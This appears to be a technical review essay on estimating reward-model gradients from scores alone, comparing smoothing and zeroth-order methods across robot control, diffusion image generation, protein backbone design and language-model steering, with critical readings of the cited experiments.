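The closest experiments on smoothing a learned scoring function come from reinforcement learning. In actor–critic methods, one network (the actor) chooses an action, such as the forces on a robot's joints, and another (the critic) predicts the total future reward. Methods such as TD3 update the actor using the gradient of the critic with respect to the action. Like a reward model, the critic receives no direct training on its gradients.

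Saglam and Kalogerias (2024), in *Compatible Gradient Approximations for Actor-Critic Algorithms*, illustrate the danger by fitting curves to points on the function 1/(1 + 25x²). For example, the degree-10 polynomial through 11 evenly spaced points from −1 to 1 has a slope of −79 at x = 1, where the true slope is −0.07.

Smoothing ties the gradient back to the values. Let r* be the quantity that r is supposed to predict, and e = r − r* the model's error. Then the gradients of the two smoothed functions differ by

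E[e(x + μu) u] / μ.

Saglam and Kalogerias bound the length of this vector by ε√d/μ, where ε is the root-mean-square error over the cloud. The factor √d is unnecessary. Along any unit vector v, the difference is the average of e(v·u), divided by μ. Since v·u has mean 0 and variance 1, any constant part of the error cancels and the rest contributes at most its standard deviation σₑ. Adding the smoothing bias of r* gives

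‖∇r_μ(x) − ∇r*(x)‖ ≤ σₑ/μ + μL√d,

where L is now the smoothness constant of r* and ripples in the model count only through σₑ. The model has to be accurate at the perturbed inputs, up to a constant, because those are the only places where the estimator uses it. The bound is demanding, however. With σₑ = 0.1, d = 100 and L = 1, the best radius is 0.1 and the bound is 2, which guarantees nothing about a gradient of length 1.

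In their main experiment, Saglam and Kalogerias replaced the critic's gradient in TD3 with a forward-difference estimate on six simulated robots. The average final reward rose from 4,225 to 5,285 on the Ant robot and from 60 to 123 on Swimmer. The new method was significantly better than both methods it was compared with on three robots and about equal on the other three. Saglam and Kalogerias attribute the improvement to the gradient estimate, which they describe as the only difference from TD3. But they also list a learning rate for the new method's actor that is one-sixth as large as TD3's, so the slower learning rate may have helped.

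They tried radii from 0.025 to 0.125 and found that performance got worse below 0.1. That fits the term σₑ/μ, but μ also controls how widely the robot explores during training, and less exploration could explain the result just as well. Because the robot explores with the same μ, the critic is trained on actions perturbed by about as much as the estimator's queries. A reward model, by contrast, is normally trained on finished answers or images, without copies that have Gaussian noise added.

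Smoothing doesn't always help. Na and Lee (2026) used it to train both critic and actor in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing*, and compared the result with DDPG, a forerunner of TD3. When they cut the reward into discrete steps, smoothing gave a higher average on six of seven tasks, though some gains were small. With the usual continuous rewards, it gave a lower average on five of the seven, including HalfCheetah, where the average fell from 4,276 to 189. Na and Lee say smoothing bias would explain such drops. But their actor update also uses the high-variance one-point estimator with no baseline, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop came from smoothing and how much from the poor estimator.

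Both papers belong to a line of work that includes *Smoothed Action Value Functions for Learning Gaussian Policies* (2018), which trained a network to predict the smoothed values directly. *Zeroth-order Deterministic Policy Gradient* (Kumar, Pappas and colleagues, 2020) compared the rewards from pairs of simulated runs that differed in their first action, instead of using a critic. This removes the model error e. For a reward model, the equivalent would be asking people to rate every perturbed output.

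The evidence supports smoothing where a critic is irregular and the perturbed inputs are similar to its training data. That evidence comes from experiments on actions with at most 17 coordinates. The critics in them also kept learning from fresh data, which can correct errors that a fixed reward model would keep.

### One function for every query

A service can change its model, its instructions to a judge or its scaling of scores without notice. If an update raises all scores by 0.05 between the two queries of an antithetic pair, then with d = 100 and μ = 0.01 it adds a vector of length about 0.05 × 10 / 0.02 = 25 to that pair's estimate. This vector's direction is random, so the error shrinks as we average more pairs. The forward-difference form is more vulnerable to such updates because all K directions share one score at x. If the update comes just after that query, then with K = 100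 the averaged estimate still contains an error of length about 5. Sending the two queries of each antithetic pair together makes an update less likely to fall between them.

An update that changes the shape of the reward is harder to handle. Gradient estimates from before and after the update are for different functions, and a running average or least-squares fit mixes them, so past scores should be discarded when the model changes.

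Some services also score an output relative to others in the same batch. Subtracting the batch average does little harm because it acts as a baseline, but dividing by the batch's standard deviation removes information about how steep the reward is. When a batch holds only perturbed copies of one output, that standard deviation is about μ‖g‖, so the estimated gradient has a length of about 1/μ however flat the reward is.

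### Probes

A few hundred queries can test most of these conditions. Curvature comes from the second difference along a direction p of length 1,

[r(x + tp) − 2r(x) + r(x − tp)] / t².

The result depends on the distance t. For the ripple above, it reaches nearly 500 at t = 0.001 but never exceeds 29 at t = 0.05. Noise with standard deviation s in each score adds an error of √6 s/t², which is 24 for s = t = 0.1. Measuring at several distances and repeating each query helps separate the possible causes.

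| Behaviour of r near x | Second difference as t shrinks | Same queries again |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Settles quickly | Same result |
| Ripple | Rises, then settles at a large value | Same result |
| Jump at x | Keeps growing as 1/t² | Same result |
| Noise | Keeps growing as 1/t² | Different result |

*On the Numerical Performance of Derivative-Free Optimization Methods Based on Finite-Difference Approximations* (2021) describes two rules, due to Moré and Wild, for choosing t. The second difference, before division by t², should be much larger than the noise, and the change in the function should be small compared with the function's value. The second rule makes no sense for a reward model trained on comparisons, because adding 100 to every score would satisfy it without changing any comparison. It is better to compare the change with the spread of scores among ordinary outputs. The paper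 also warns that existing ways of estimating curvature under noise are not robust. Its own procedure re-estimates the curvature whenever the optimiser has to take unusually short steps, which is sensible here too. *Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization* (2021) gives a more systematic search, which narrows a bracket around a suitable distance and provably stops after finitely many trials.

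Second differences along random directions can badly underestimate L. If a reward has a curvature of 100 in one of 1,000 coordinates and none in the others, L is 100, but the average curvature over random directions is 0.1. Including the estimated gradient and the optimiser's latest step among the directions can help, but the largest value found is still only a lower limit on L.

To detect drift, we can keep about 20 reference outputs and score them again every thousand queries or so. If the service is deterministic, any change in these scores suggests drift. If it is noisy, the average shift has to exceed about one standard deviation of a single score before we can detect it clearly with 20 outputs. We also need to check the differences between the reference scores, because a shift common to all outputs does not change the gradient, but a change in the differences may. Sending the same output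 in different batches shows whether the other outputs in a batch affect its score.

Unfamiliar inputs are the hardest to detect. One check is to perturb x at growing radii and plot the scores, though a smooth concave reward can also make them fall steadily. With d = 1000, a curvature of −1 in every coordinate and μ = 0.1, such a reward falls by 5 on average. A stronger warning sign is good and bad outputs falling to the same score, which suggests that the model is scoring the noise.

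A more direct check uses pairs of outputs for which people have already chosen the better one. We can add noise of radius μ to both members of 200 such pairs and count how often the model still agrees with the choice. At an accuracy of about 80%, the standard error is roughly 3 percentage points. The largest radius without a clear loss of accuracy is a reasonable upper limit for μ. If that limit is below the smallest radius that evaluation noise and rounding allow, perturbing the outputs directly won't work. Perturbing a generator's latent noise instead may keep the inputs closer to the reward model's training data.

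### A valid gradient of the model

Even an estimate that passes every probe is valid only for the reward model, not for human preference. Suppose an image reward model has learned to score images in exact proportion to the strength of their colours. This reward is linear, so L is zero and smoothing causes no bias at any radius. If the scores are also exact, the service is stable and the training images cover every strength of colour, the estimator will converge on the right gradient of r. That gradient always points towards stronger colours, although most people like them only up to a point.

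More queries can't expose this mistake because they return only r. The bound with σₑ accounts for the difference between r and people's judgments of the perturbed outputs, but measuring σₑ requires new human ratings of those outputs. Without these ratings, an optimiser could follow an accurate gradient of r into reward over-optimisation.

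## Estimating reward gradients for image and protein generators

Searching for better latent noise z can raise the reward of a generated output x = G(z) without retraining the generator G. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) studied this search in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* and proposed three ways to run it when the reward model returns only scores. Their generator, Stable Diffusion v1.5, is a diffusion model, which turns an array of random numbers into an image through a series of denoising steps. They used 50 steps, with fresh random noise added at each one. They optimised the starting array and the added noise together, a total of more than 800,000 numbers per image.

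Optimising the added noise as well as the starting array was faster than optimising the starting array alone when gradients were exact, but the benefit is less certain when they are estimated. When K is small, the gain per query is roughly proportional to the squared length of the gradient divided by d. Including the added noise makes d about 51 times larger, so it helps only if the squared length grows by a larger factor.

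### Three ways to perturb

Let g be the gradient of the reward at x, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of the generator's output x = G(z) with respect to z. By the chain rule, the gradient of the reward with respect to z is Jᵀg. For a colour image of 512 × 512 pixels and 16,384 latent numbers, J has about 13 billion entries, but a single backward pass can compute Jᵀh for any fixed vector h without storing J, by differentiating h·G(z) with respect to z.

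Jᵀg keeps only the part of g that lies in directions the generator can move its output. In one of Tang and colleagues' toy examples, every output lies on a horizontal line and the reward is the height. The gradient g points straight up, so Jᵀg is zero, and no change to the noise can improve the reward.

The three estimators below differ in what they perturb and whether they use J. In the last one, x′ is G(z + μu).

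| Estimator | Formula for one direction | Average for small μ |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-map | [r(G(z + μu)) − r(x)] u / μ | Jᵀg |
| Perturbed-image | [r(x + μu) − r(x)] Jᵀu / μ | Jᵀg |
| Image-difference | [r(x′) − r(x)] Jᵀ(x′ − x) / μ² | JᵀJJᵀg |

The whole-map estimator treats r(G(z)) as one function of z, so it also works when the generator is closed. It runs the generator once for every direction.

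The perturbed-image estimator generates one image, queries the reward model on noisy copies of it, and backpropagates the estimated gradient g through the open generator. It doesn't have to generate more images, but the reward model has to score noisy ones, which may be unlike anything in its training data.

The image-difference estimator perturbs the generator's input noise, generates a new image for each direction, and weights the change in the image by the change in score. It then backpropagates the result through the generator. The reward model scores only images that the generator made from slightly different noise, so they contain no added static.

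### Does the image-difference estimator recover the gradient?

A first-order expansion shows that the average of [r(x′) − r(x)](x′ − x) is approximately a constant times g only for special generators. Tang and colleagues state the result without this restriction, by a proof similar to Nesterov's. *Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats the perturbed-image and image-difference estimators as equal up to a scaling factor.

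For small μ, the image changes by μJu and the score by μ(g·Ju). Their product divided by μ² is (g·Ju)Ju. Since the average of uuᵀ is the identity matrix, the estimator averages to JJᵀg rather than g. Backpropagating JJᵀg through the generator gives JᵀJ(Jᵀg), which is the correct latent gradient, Jᵀg, multiplied by JᵀJ.

Suppose a generator has two latent coordinates and stretches the first by a factor of 3 while leaving the second unchanged. If the reward's gradient at the image is (1, 3), the correct latent gradient is (3, 3), which weights both coordinates equally. The image-difference estimator has a mean of (27, 3), which gives the first coordinate nine times the weight of the second and points 39 degrees away from the correct gradient. Averaging over more directions does not remove this bias.

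The error disappears if the generator stretches all the latent directions that affect the image by the same factor. Otherwise the estimator gives too much weight to the directions that change the image most. The estimate still points uphill, because its inner product with the true latent gradient is ‖JJᵀg‖², which is positive unless that gradient is zero. An optimiser can therefore reasonably follow it, although it is not a measurement of the reward's gradient.

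The reshaping can greatly reduce the variance. Suppose that 100 of 16,384 latent directions change the image ten times as strongly as the others, and that the reward is linear in the image. The table gives the variance for one direction divided by the squared length of the mean. It covers first a reward that depends only on the image changes made by the strong directions, then a reward that depends only on the changes made by the others.

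| Estimator | Reward depends on the 100 strong directions | Reward depends on the others |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-map | 16,385 | 16,385 |
| Perturbed-image | 264 | 26,285 |
| Image-difference | 103 | 1,016,285 |

The means of all three estimators point the same way in both cases, so the comparison is fair. The image-difference estimator is by far the best when the reward depends on features that the generator changes readily, which might include overall composition or colour, and by far the worst when it depends on details that the generator barely changes. Knowing J doesn't guarantee an advantage over treating the whole map as a black box. The perturbed-image estimator gets even noisier if part of g points towards images that the generator can't make, because that part adds variance to the estimate before J removes it.

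### An aesthetic scorer as a closed service

Tang and colleagues tested the estimators with a scorer trained on human ratings of how attractive images are. They used only its scores, as they would have to with a model behind a company's interface. A second reward was the image's JPEG file size, which has no derivative. They gave each method about the same computing time per step, which allowed 16 directions for the whole-map estimator, 8 for the perturbed-image estimator and 4 for the image-difference estimator. The radii were 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02, respectively.

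Across 1,000 random seeds, the image-difference estimator used the fewest queries but improved fastest and ended with the highest score on both rewards. The whole-map estimator was the slowest. Its scores varied so much that the paper plots the best reward found so far instead of the current one, which makes this estimator look better than it was. The ranking matches the left-hand column of the table above, so both rewards may depend mainly on features that the generator changes easily.

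The perturbed-image estimator did poorly on the aesthetic scorer. Tang and colleagues say this is because the scorer works only on proper images. But if they perturbed pixels on the usual scale from −1 to 1, a radius of 0.01 is little more than one grey level out of 256, and the noisy copies would look normal to a person. High variance is another possible cause, because the estimator used only eight directions for an image with hundreds of thousands of coordinates. Scoring the same images with and without the noise would have distinguished the two explanations.

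Optimisation with exact gradients took far fewer steps than with any of the estimates. It raised the average aesthetic score from 5.37 to 7.20 in three minutes, while best-of-N reached 6.53 in ten minutes.

### The black duck that turned white

Optimising a reward can produce images that score higher but no longer fit the prompt. Tang and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a black duck and used the average brightness of all pixels as the reward. After about 20 steps the duck looked blue, and after 50 it was white. The optimiser had moved the noise to a region that random sampling almost never reaches, where the generator is unreliable. Neither estimation error nor a flaw in a learned reward model caused the failure, because the reward was a fixed formula with exact gradients.

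In high dimensions, that region includes the vector of all zeros. This vector has the highest density of any point under a Gaussian distribution, but a random draw almost never lands near it because almost all draws have a length close to √d. Stable Diffusion produced an unrecognisable image from it. A vector made of four copies of the same random quarter also gave a poor image despite having a typical length, so checking the length isn't enough to rule out bad inputs.

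The regulariser that Tang and colleagues propose tests whether z still looks like independent Gaussian numbers. It cuts z into m blocks of k numbers each and computes the length M₁ of the average block. The chance of an average at least this long is at most

p₁ = min(1, 2 exp(−mM₁² / 2k)).

A second bound, p₂, applies the same idea to the covariance of the blocks, which should be close to the identity matrix. The optimiser then maximises

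r(G(z)) + γ · average of [log p₁ + log p₂],

where the average is over random reorderings of the coordinates of z and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Tang and colleagues recommend k = 2 and use 100 reorderings per step.

The 16,384 latent numbers form 8,192 blocks of two. For ordinary random noise, the bound p₁ is usually close to 1 and adds no penalty. If an optimiser adds 0.1 to every number, M₁² is about 0.02 and log p₁ falls to about −40, even though the length of z grows by only 0.5%, which is within its normal variation.

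With the penalty, brightness rose a little more slowly and the animals matched their prompts much better. The effect was smaller for three scorers trained on human preferences, which already give lower scores to implausible images. When the aesthetic score was the target, the penalty stopped two other preference scores from falling. The penalty is a known function of z, so its exact gradient can be computed without queries and added to an estimated reward gradient. Tang and colleagues didn't use the penalty in their closed-service test, so they didn't show how well this combination works.

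The penalty also can't correct a reward model that gives higher scores to the wrong images among those the generator normally makes. Tang and colleagues treat this problem as a separate form of reward hacking and don't address it.

### ZeNO

Many recent generators produce an image in one step, so it is practical to generate thousands of candidates. The ZeNO algorithm in *Gradient-Free Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Generative Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses this speed and needs no derivative of the generator or the reward.

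```
Input: generator G, queried reward r, random noise z,
       radius μ = 0.1, step size η = 1.5,
       K = 16 candidates per step, T = 200 steps

repeat T times:
    for k = 1 to K, in parallel:
        draw u_k: d independent normal numbers
        a_k ← r(G(√(1 − μ²) z + μu_k))
    m ← average of the K scores
    v ← average of (a_k − m) u_k
    draw fresh normal noise e
    z ← √(1 − μ²) z + μe + ηv
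    rescale z to length √d
return G(z)
```

The paper derives this procedure from control theory, but v is μ times the familiar one-point estimator with the average score as its baseline. Dividing by K instead of K − 1 multiplies the estimate by 15/16. On average, each step therefore moves z by 0.14 times the gradient of the smoothed reward. The factor √(1 − μ²) keeps the perturbed noise at its normal length. Each run scores 3,200 candidates, and the paper reports the best reward found during the run.

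The fresh noise e makes ZeNO a sampler as well as an optimiser. Physicists call this combination of small uphill steps and random noise Langevin dynamics. If the gradient estimates are accurate enough, the noise vectors approximately follow a density proportional to the original Gaussian density times exp(28r). The values of μ, η and K set the factor of 28, so a service that doubled all its scores would double the exponent. The step size therefore has to suit the scale of the reward. If the 16 scores have a standard deviation of more than about 0.27, the error in ηv exceeds the fresh noise and the approximation becomes doubtful.

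Kim and colleagues compared ZeNO with best-of-N and with two methods, ORIGEN and Ψ-Sampler, that backpropagate through both the generator and the reward. They gave every method the same number of generator calls. The table shows the average score for each of four one-step generators from PickScore, a reward model trained on people's choices between images. The random walk moves z without using the scores.

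| Generator | Random walk | Best-of-N | ORIGEN | Ψ-Sampler | ZeNO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMD2 | 20.49 | 22.29 | 21.83 | 22.56 | 22.68 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 21.65 | 23.08 | 21.50 | 23.35 | 23.43 |
| LCM | 18.53 | 20.65 | 18.83 | 21.11 | 21.53 |
| DFGAN | 19.48 | 21.33 | 20.98 | 20.81 | 21.34 |

ZeNO had the highest score in every row, though its lead over best-of-N was only 0.01 on DFGAN. On a newer preference model, HPSv3, Ψ-Sampler scored 14.27, compared with 14.19 for ZeNO and 13.69 for best-of-N.

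These results don't show that estimated gradients are better than exact ones. Kim and colleagues argue that exact gradients can reflect local quirks of a generator and its reward, which smoothing would average out. That may be why ORIGEN, which uses exact gradients, did worse than a random walk on SDXL-Turbo, but unsuitable settings could also explain it. Ψ-Sampler also uses exact gradients, and it came close to ZeNO on three of the four generators. Tang and colleagues made large gains with exact gradients too.

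The small lead over best-of-N suggests that these rewards are far from linear in z. If they were linear, the best of 3,200 random draws would score about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean. A search that used the same 3,200 scores to estimate the gradient, then moved along it to a point of length √d, would reach about 52 standard deviations for d = 16,384. Real rewards evidently curve or level off long before that. Best-of-N also improves very slowly once N is large, since doubling the number of draws to 6,400 would add less than 0.2 standard deviations.

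Best-of-N can score all its images at once, whereas ZeNO has to take its 200 steps in order. Best-of-N would therefore finish much sooner with many graphics cards, or with a scoring service that is slow to reply but accepts large batches. On a single card with SDXL-Turbo, best-of-N started ahead, at 22.81 against 22.50, but after 300 seconds ZeNO led, at 23.52 against 23.20.

### Counting, position and flat rewards

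GenEval automatically tests whether an image matches its prompt. It uses an object detector to check, for example, how many objects the image shows or where they are. Its score has no useful derivative, so the gradient-based methods couldn't be used with it.

| Generator and task | Random walk | Best-of-N | ZeNO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMD2, counting | 0.163 | 0.838 | 0.950 |
| DMD2, position | 0.090 | 0.840 | 0.760 |
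| SDXL-Turbo, counting | 0.513 | 0.925 | 0.963 |
| SDXL-Turbo, position | 0.250 | 0.900 | 0.680 |

ZeNO won on counting but lost on position. Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to its dependence on the starting noise, because small steps from one starting point may never reach an image with the right layout. A flat reward adds to the problem. If all 16 candidates get the same score, every a_k − m is zero, so v is zero and the step is purely random. Best-of-N doesn't need a slope, and it tries unrelated layouts. An obvious remedy is to use the first few hundred queries for independent draws and start ZeNO from the best of them.

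On SDXL-Turbo, the average aesthetic score was 6.00 with μ = 0.1 but about 4.58 with μ = 0.22 or more. The larger values also add more fresh noise to z at each step, so the lower score could come from a bad smoothing radius, too much random movement, or both. Leaving out the final rescaling lowered the PickScore from 23.43 to 23.01. Rescaling corrects only the length of z, and the image from noise made of four copies of one quarter shows that noise of normal length can still be abnormal. Adding Tang and colleagues' penalty would check more of the noise's structure without extra queries.

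### Protein backbones

Some rewards in protein design can't realistically be differentiated. Kim and colleagues applied ZeNO to a one-step generator of protein backbones, the chains of atoms that determine a protein's overall shape. To compute the reward, one model, ProteinMPNN, proposes amino-acid sequences that might fold into the generated backbone, and another, ESMFold, predicts the shape each sequence would take. The reward is minus the distance between the backbone and the closest prediction. A backbone counts as designable if that distance is below 2 ångströms.

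The latent noise here consists of a position and a rotation for each amino acid. Adding Gaussian noise to a rotation matrix generally gives a matrix that is not a rotation, so ZeNO multiplies each rotation by a small random rotation instead. It estimates separate updates for positions and rotations and limits the size of both.

| Generator | Share designable | Average distance (Å) |
|---|---|---|
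| Small | 0.03 | 7.93 |
| Small with ZeNO | 0.15 | 5.67 |
| Medium | 0.14 | 4.78 |
| Medium with ZeNO | 0.32 | 3.54 |

The variety of the structures didn't fall. The paper also reports that the optimised one-step generators beat older five-step generators, which had designable shares of 0.04 and 0.09. That comparison counts only the final generation, not the candidates that ZeNO generated and scored during the search. A best-of-N baseline with the same number of scored candidates would have been more informative.

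The experiment uses the same distance as both the reward and the measure of success, so the results would look just as good if the search exploited an error in ESMFold. It shows that ZeNO can optimise a noisy pipeline with no derivative, but not that more of the proteins would fold correctly in a laboratory.

### Training the generator with estimated gradients

Noise optimisation has to start again for every image, so someone who can retrain the generator may prefer to make the queries only during training. *Aligning Few-Step Generative Models by Amortizing Sample-based Variational Inference* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents FAV, which generates a group of outputs and computes a small displacement for each. One part of the displacement follows the reward gradient, another pulls outputs towards samples from the original generator, and the rest pushes outputs apart to preserve variety.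 FAV then trains the generator to produce the displaced outputs directly.

For rewards without a gradient, a version called FAV-B uses the antithetic Gaussian estimator with K = 16 and a radius of 0.005. Each training step in the image experiments generates 16 outputs for each of 8 classes, and each output needs 32 queries, so one step takes 4,096 queries. The 200 steps of the aesthetic test take about 820,000 queries, which is less than one per image if the trained generator goes on to produce a million images. Each displacement is a weighted average over the group, which cancels some of the errors in the individual gradient estimates.

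On the aesthetic scorer, FAV-B learned less efficiently than FAV with exact gradients. In the same time, though, it reached a much higher score than Flow-GRPO, a policy-gradient method that also uses only scores, run with a penalty for drifting from the original model. FAV-B perturbed the image's representation inside CLIP, the open image encoder on which this scorer is built. This requires access to the encoder, so only the scorer's last layers are treated as a black box. A perturbed representation may also match no real image, in which case those layers again receive unfamiliar inputs.

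Two other tests rewarded images for having small or large JPEG files, and FAV-B perturbed the compressed array from which the generator's decoder produces the image. It again beat Flow-GRPO, taking 40 training steps in the time Flow-GRPO took 120. This setting works with a fully closed reward, but file size isn't a learned preference. FAV-B has not yet been shown to train a generator from a preference model that accepts only finished images.

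### Reward-weighted noise

The policy-gradient methods used to fine-tune diffusion models already contain a smoothing estimator. At each denoising step, the sampler computes a mean and adds noise, so the next state is mean + σu. The gradient of the log-probability of that state with respect to the mean is u/σ. Multiplying it by the reward of the finished image gives

r(x)u/σ,

which is the one-point estimator with a smoothing radius of σ. By the smoothing identity, its average is the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the mean of that step. Subtracting the average reward of a group of images, as many of these methods do, is the usual baseline.

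*Reward Score Matching* builds on this identity to put many fine-tuning methods into one framework. Methods that use only reward scores multiply the reward by the sampler's noise, while methods that use exact gradients often apply them to a rough prediction of the finished image. These predictions are poor early in sampling, when the state is mostly noise, which causes a large bias. The score-only estimate has no such bias if the sampler runs to the end, but its variance is largest late in sampling, when σ is small.

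This suggests using more directions at the noisier steps. TempFlow-GRPO, a policy-gradient method, tries six continuations at each step. The paper raised the number from four at the first step to ten at the second-to-last and dropped the last step, whose estimates were too noisy to be worth computing. With the same total number, the aesthetic score rose faster.

For GenEval, it instead put all the extra continuations into the first few steps, where the layout of an image takes shape. The model matched TempFlow-GRPO's score of 0.97 with an estimated fifth of the training compute. The estimate relies on the published curve for TempFlow-GRPO rather than a new run. The best place for the queries therefore depends on what the reward measures as well as on the variance.

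An ordinary noise search can also shrink the smoothing radius as it runs, starting wide to average out ripples and ending narrow to reduce smoothing bias. When scores are noisy, shrinking the radius from 0.3 to 0.03 takes a hundred times as many directions to keep the noise error constant, so the schedule should stop at the smallest radius that the noise and rounding allow.

### Trust regions and surrogates

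A trust-region search draws candidates within a certain distance of the current noise and moves to the best one if that improves the score, without estimating a gradient. It widens the region after a success and narrows it after a failure. Only the order of the scores matters, so rescaling them has no effect. If the scores are exact, the reward never falls.

Trust-region search gives up some efficiency for this safety. For a linear reward and 16 Gaussian candidates, the best candidate improves the score by about 1.8 standard deviations of the candidates' scores. A step of the same length along the gradient estimated from all 16 improves it by about 4. With K candidates, the gradient step gains about √K standard deviations and the best candidate about √(2 ln K), so the gap widens as K grows. Trust-region search is more attractive when the reward has jumps or the largest safe step is unknown.

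Another option is to fit an open, differentiable model to the scores already collected and backpropagate through this surrogate. This reuses every query, but, as with the original reward model, matching the scores doesn't guarantee matching the gradients. A surrogate with one weight for each of 16,384 latent numbers would also need more than 16,384 scores. Fitting a small model on top of an open image encoder such as CLIP is more practical, because the encoder reduces the image to several hundred numbers.

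After each step, a new query shows whether the score changed as much as the surrogate predicted. If the actual change is much smaller, the next step should be shorter and the surrogate needs new data. A more careful approach uses the surrogate's gradient as the guess in Ryabchenko and colleagues' estimator, whose average doesn't depend on the guess.

### Which variable to perturb

The choice depends first on which parts of the system are open.

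| Access | What to perturb | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of both G and r | Nothing: backpropagate | The noise can still become abnormal |
| Weights of G, scores from r | z, with the image-difference estimator | The direction is reshaped by the generator |
| G accepts a noise vector, scores from r | z, with the whole-map estimator or ZeNO | Variance grows with d |
| G accepts only a prompt and a seed | Nothing: use best-of-N | Slow improvement at large N |
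| The encoder of r, but not its last layers | The encoder's output | It may match no real image |
| Permission to retrain G | Generated outputs or the sampler's noise | Hundreds of thousands of queries |

For measuring the gradient when G is open, the perturbed-image estimator is the better choice, as long as the reward model passes the earlier checks on noisy inputs. It is the only one of the three that estimates g itself, including the part along directions in which the generator can't change the image. It also suits a slow generator, because the same image is used for all K directions. For improving an image, the image-difference estimator has the best evidence so far, although that evidence comes from one paper with two rewards. A few whole-map estimates during the optimisation can show whether it is missing changes that affect the reward.

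A seed can't replace a noise vector, because the service only uses it to start a random number generator, and even adjacent seeds such as 41 and 42 produce unrelated noise. The difference between the scores of their outputs therefore contains no information about the reward's slope.

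## Estimating reward gradients for language models

A reward model for text scores a sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Text can't change by arbitrarily small amounts, so the score has no gradient with respect to it. The random direction u therefore has to perturb continuous values at an earlier stage, which can be the language model's weights, a prompt made of vectors, or the hidden states from which the model computes each token.

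Moving the perturbation to an earlier stage doesn't by itself produce a nonzero gradient. At each position, the language model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and greedy decoding picks the token with the largest logit. A small change to the weights shifts the logits slightly, but the answer stays the same unless a different token's logit becomes the largest at some position. The score therefore changes only in jumps as the weights vary, and its gradient with respect to them is zero almost everywhere.

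### How averaging restores a slope

Suppose a one-token answer scores 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and let θ be the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". Under greedy decoding, the score jumps from 0 to 1 at θ = 0. If the model samples its answer instead, the average score is the probability of "yes", 1/(1 + exp(−θ)), which is a smooth function of θ. Adding Gaussian noise μu to θ before greedy decoding also makes the average score smooth. The table compares these options at θ = −2.

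| How the model picks its answer | Average score | Slope in θ |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | 0 |
| Sampling the token | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| Greedy, with noise of radius μ = 1 | 0.023 | 0.054 |
| Greedy, with noise of radius μ = 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

In the last row, as in the earlier step example, the noise almost never reaches the jump.

For longer answers, the average score is

J(θ) = Σ π_θ(y) r(y),

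where the sum runs over all possible answers y, and π_θ(y) is the probability that a model with weights θ writes y. Each r(y) is a fixed number, and only the probabilities change with the weights. Differentiating them gives

∇J(θ) = E[r(y) ∇log π_θ(y)],

which is the policy gradient. The derivation is the same as for the smoothing identity, with the model's own distribution over answers in place of the Gaussian. In fact, sampling a token is equivalent to adding independent random numbers from a Gumbel distribution to the logits and picking the largest. Ordinary sampling is therefore already a kind of randomised smoothing, with the noise at the logits.

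### Averaging over tokens or over weights

| What varies at random | Access to the language model | Sampling variance grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens (policy gradient) | Forward and backward passes | Length of the answer |
| Final hidden states | Hidden states and output layer | Length of the answer times width of the hidden state |
| Prompt vectors | Input vectors | Number of prompt coordinates |
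| Weights | Permission to change them, forward passes | Number of weights |

All four methods need only scores from the reward model. They send it ordinary text, so they avoid the problem of scoring noisy images. A large perturbation can still make the text incoherent.

In a policy-gradient estimate, ∇log π_θ(y) is a sum of vectors, one for each token. Each vector has an average of zero given the earlier tokens, so the vectors are uncorrelated and the average squared length of their sum grows in proportion to the number of tokens. A single score at the end of a long answer can't be used to tell which tokens contributed to it. Perturbing the weights uses one random draw for the whole answer, so the variance formula doesn't include the answer's length. But the draw has d coordinates, where d is in the billions, and the variance for one direction is (d + 1)‖g‖², where g is the gradient.

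Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, argue that the single draw makes gradient estimates more reliable, but their argument leaves out the effect of d, the number of weights. They also cite a 2019 analysis by Vemula, Sun and Bagnell that covers both effects. In its bounds, the number of samples needed grows with the square of the number of weights when exploring with weights, and with the fourth power of the answer's length when exploring with actions, which here are tokens. By these bounds alone, perturbing billions of weights looks impractical.

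### Noise in the final hidden states

Adaptive importance sampling on pre-logits (AISP) steers a single answer without changing any weights (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025, *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space*). The pre-logit is the last hidden state before the logits. In Llama-3-8B it has 4,096 numbers per token, so the pre-logits of a 128-token answer have 524,288 coordinates.

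AISP keeps a mean vector for every position in the answer, starting from zero, and repeats four steps:

1. Draw 32 noise sequences around the current means.
2. Add each sequence to the pre-logits and decode greedily, which gives 32 answers.
3. Score the answers and give each a weight proportional to exp(r/λ), with a correction that limits how far the means drift from zero.
4. Replace the means by the weighted average of the noise sequences.

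After 32 rounds it returns the best of the 1,024 answers.

The temperature λ controls how closely this resembles gradient estimation. If λ is much larger than the spread of the scores, each weight is close to (1 + (r − average r)/λ)/32. The first update is then μ²/λ times the one-point gradient estimate with the average score as its baseline, plus the average of the noise. As λ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the best answer, and Kanai and colleagues prove that a single round then amounts to best-of-N.

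Both reward models in the experiments, UltraRM and Eurus, were trained on preference data. On questions from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with Llama-3-8B and UltraRM, AISP reached an average reward of −1.39, compared with −2.38 for best-of-N, which also used 1,024 answers. Best-of-N with pre-logit noise but no updates to the noise means scored −2.30, so most of the gain came from those updates. AISP had the highest reward in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset, language model and reward model, although two of its leads were below 0.1.

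Kanai and colleagues describe the largest gain as about 40%, but that percentage is meaningless because the reward's zero point is arbitrary. The difference of 0.99 is more informative, and corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons if UltraRM's scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula. GPT-4, acting as an independent judge, preferred AISP's answer in 51.3% of comparisons and the best-of-N answer in 42.0%, so AISP won only about 55% of those with a winner. Much of the extra reward apparently didn't reflect anything GPT-4 valued. Over all 12 combinations, AISP won more comparisons than best-of-N in nine, tied in two and lost in one.

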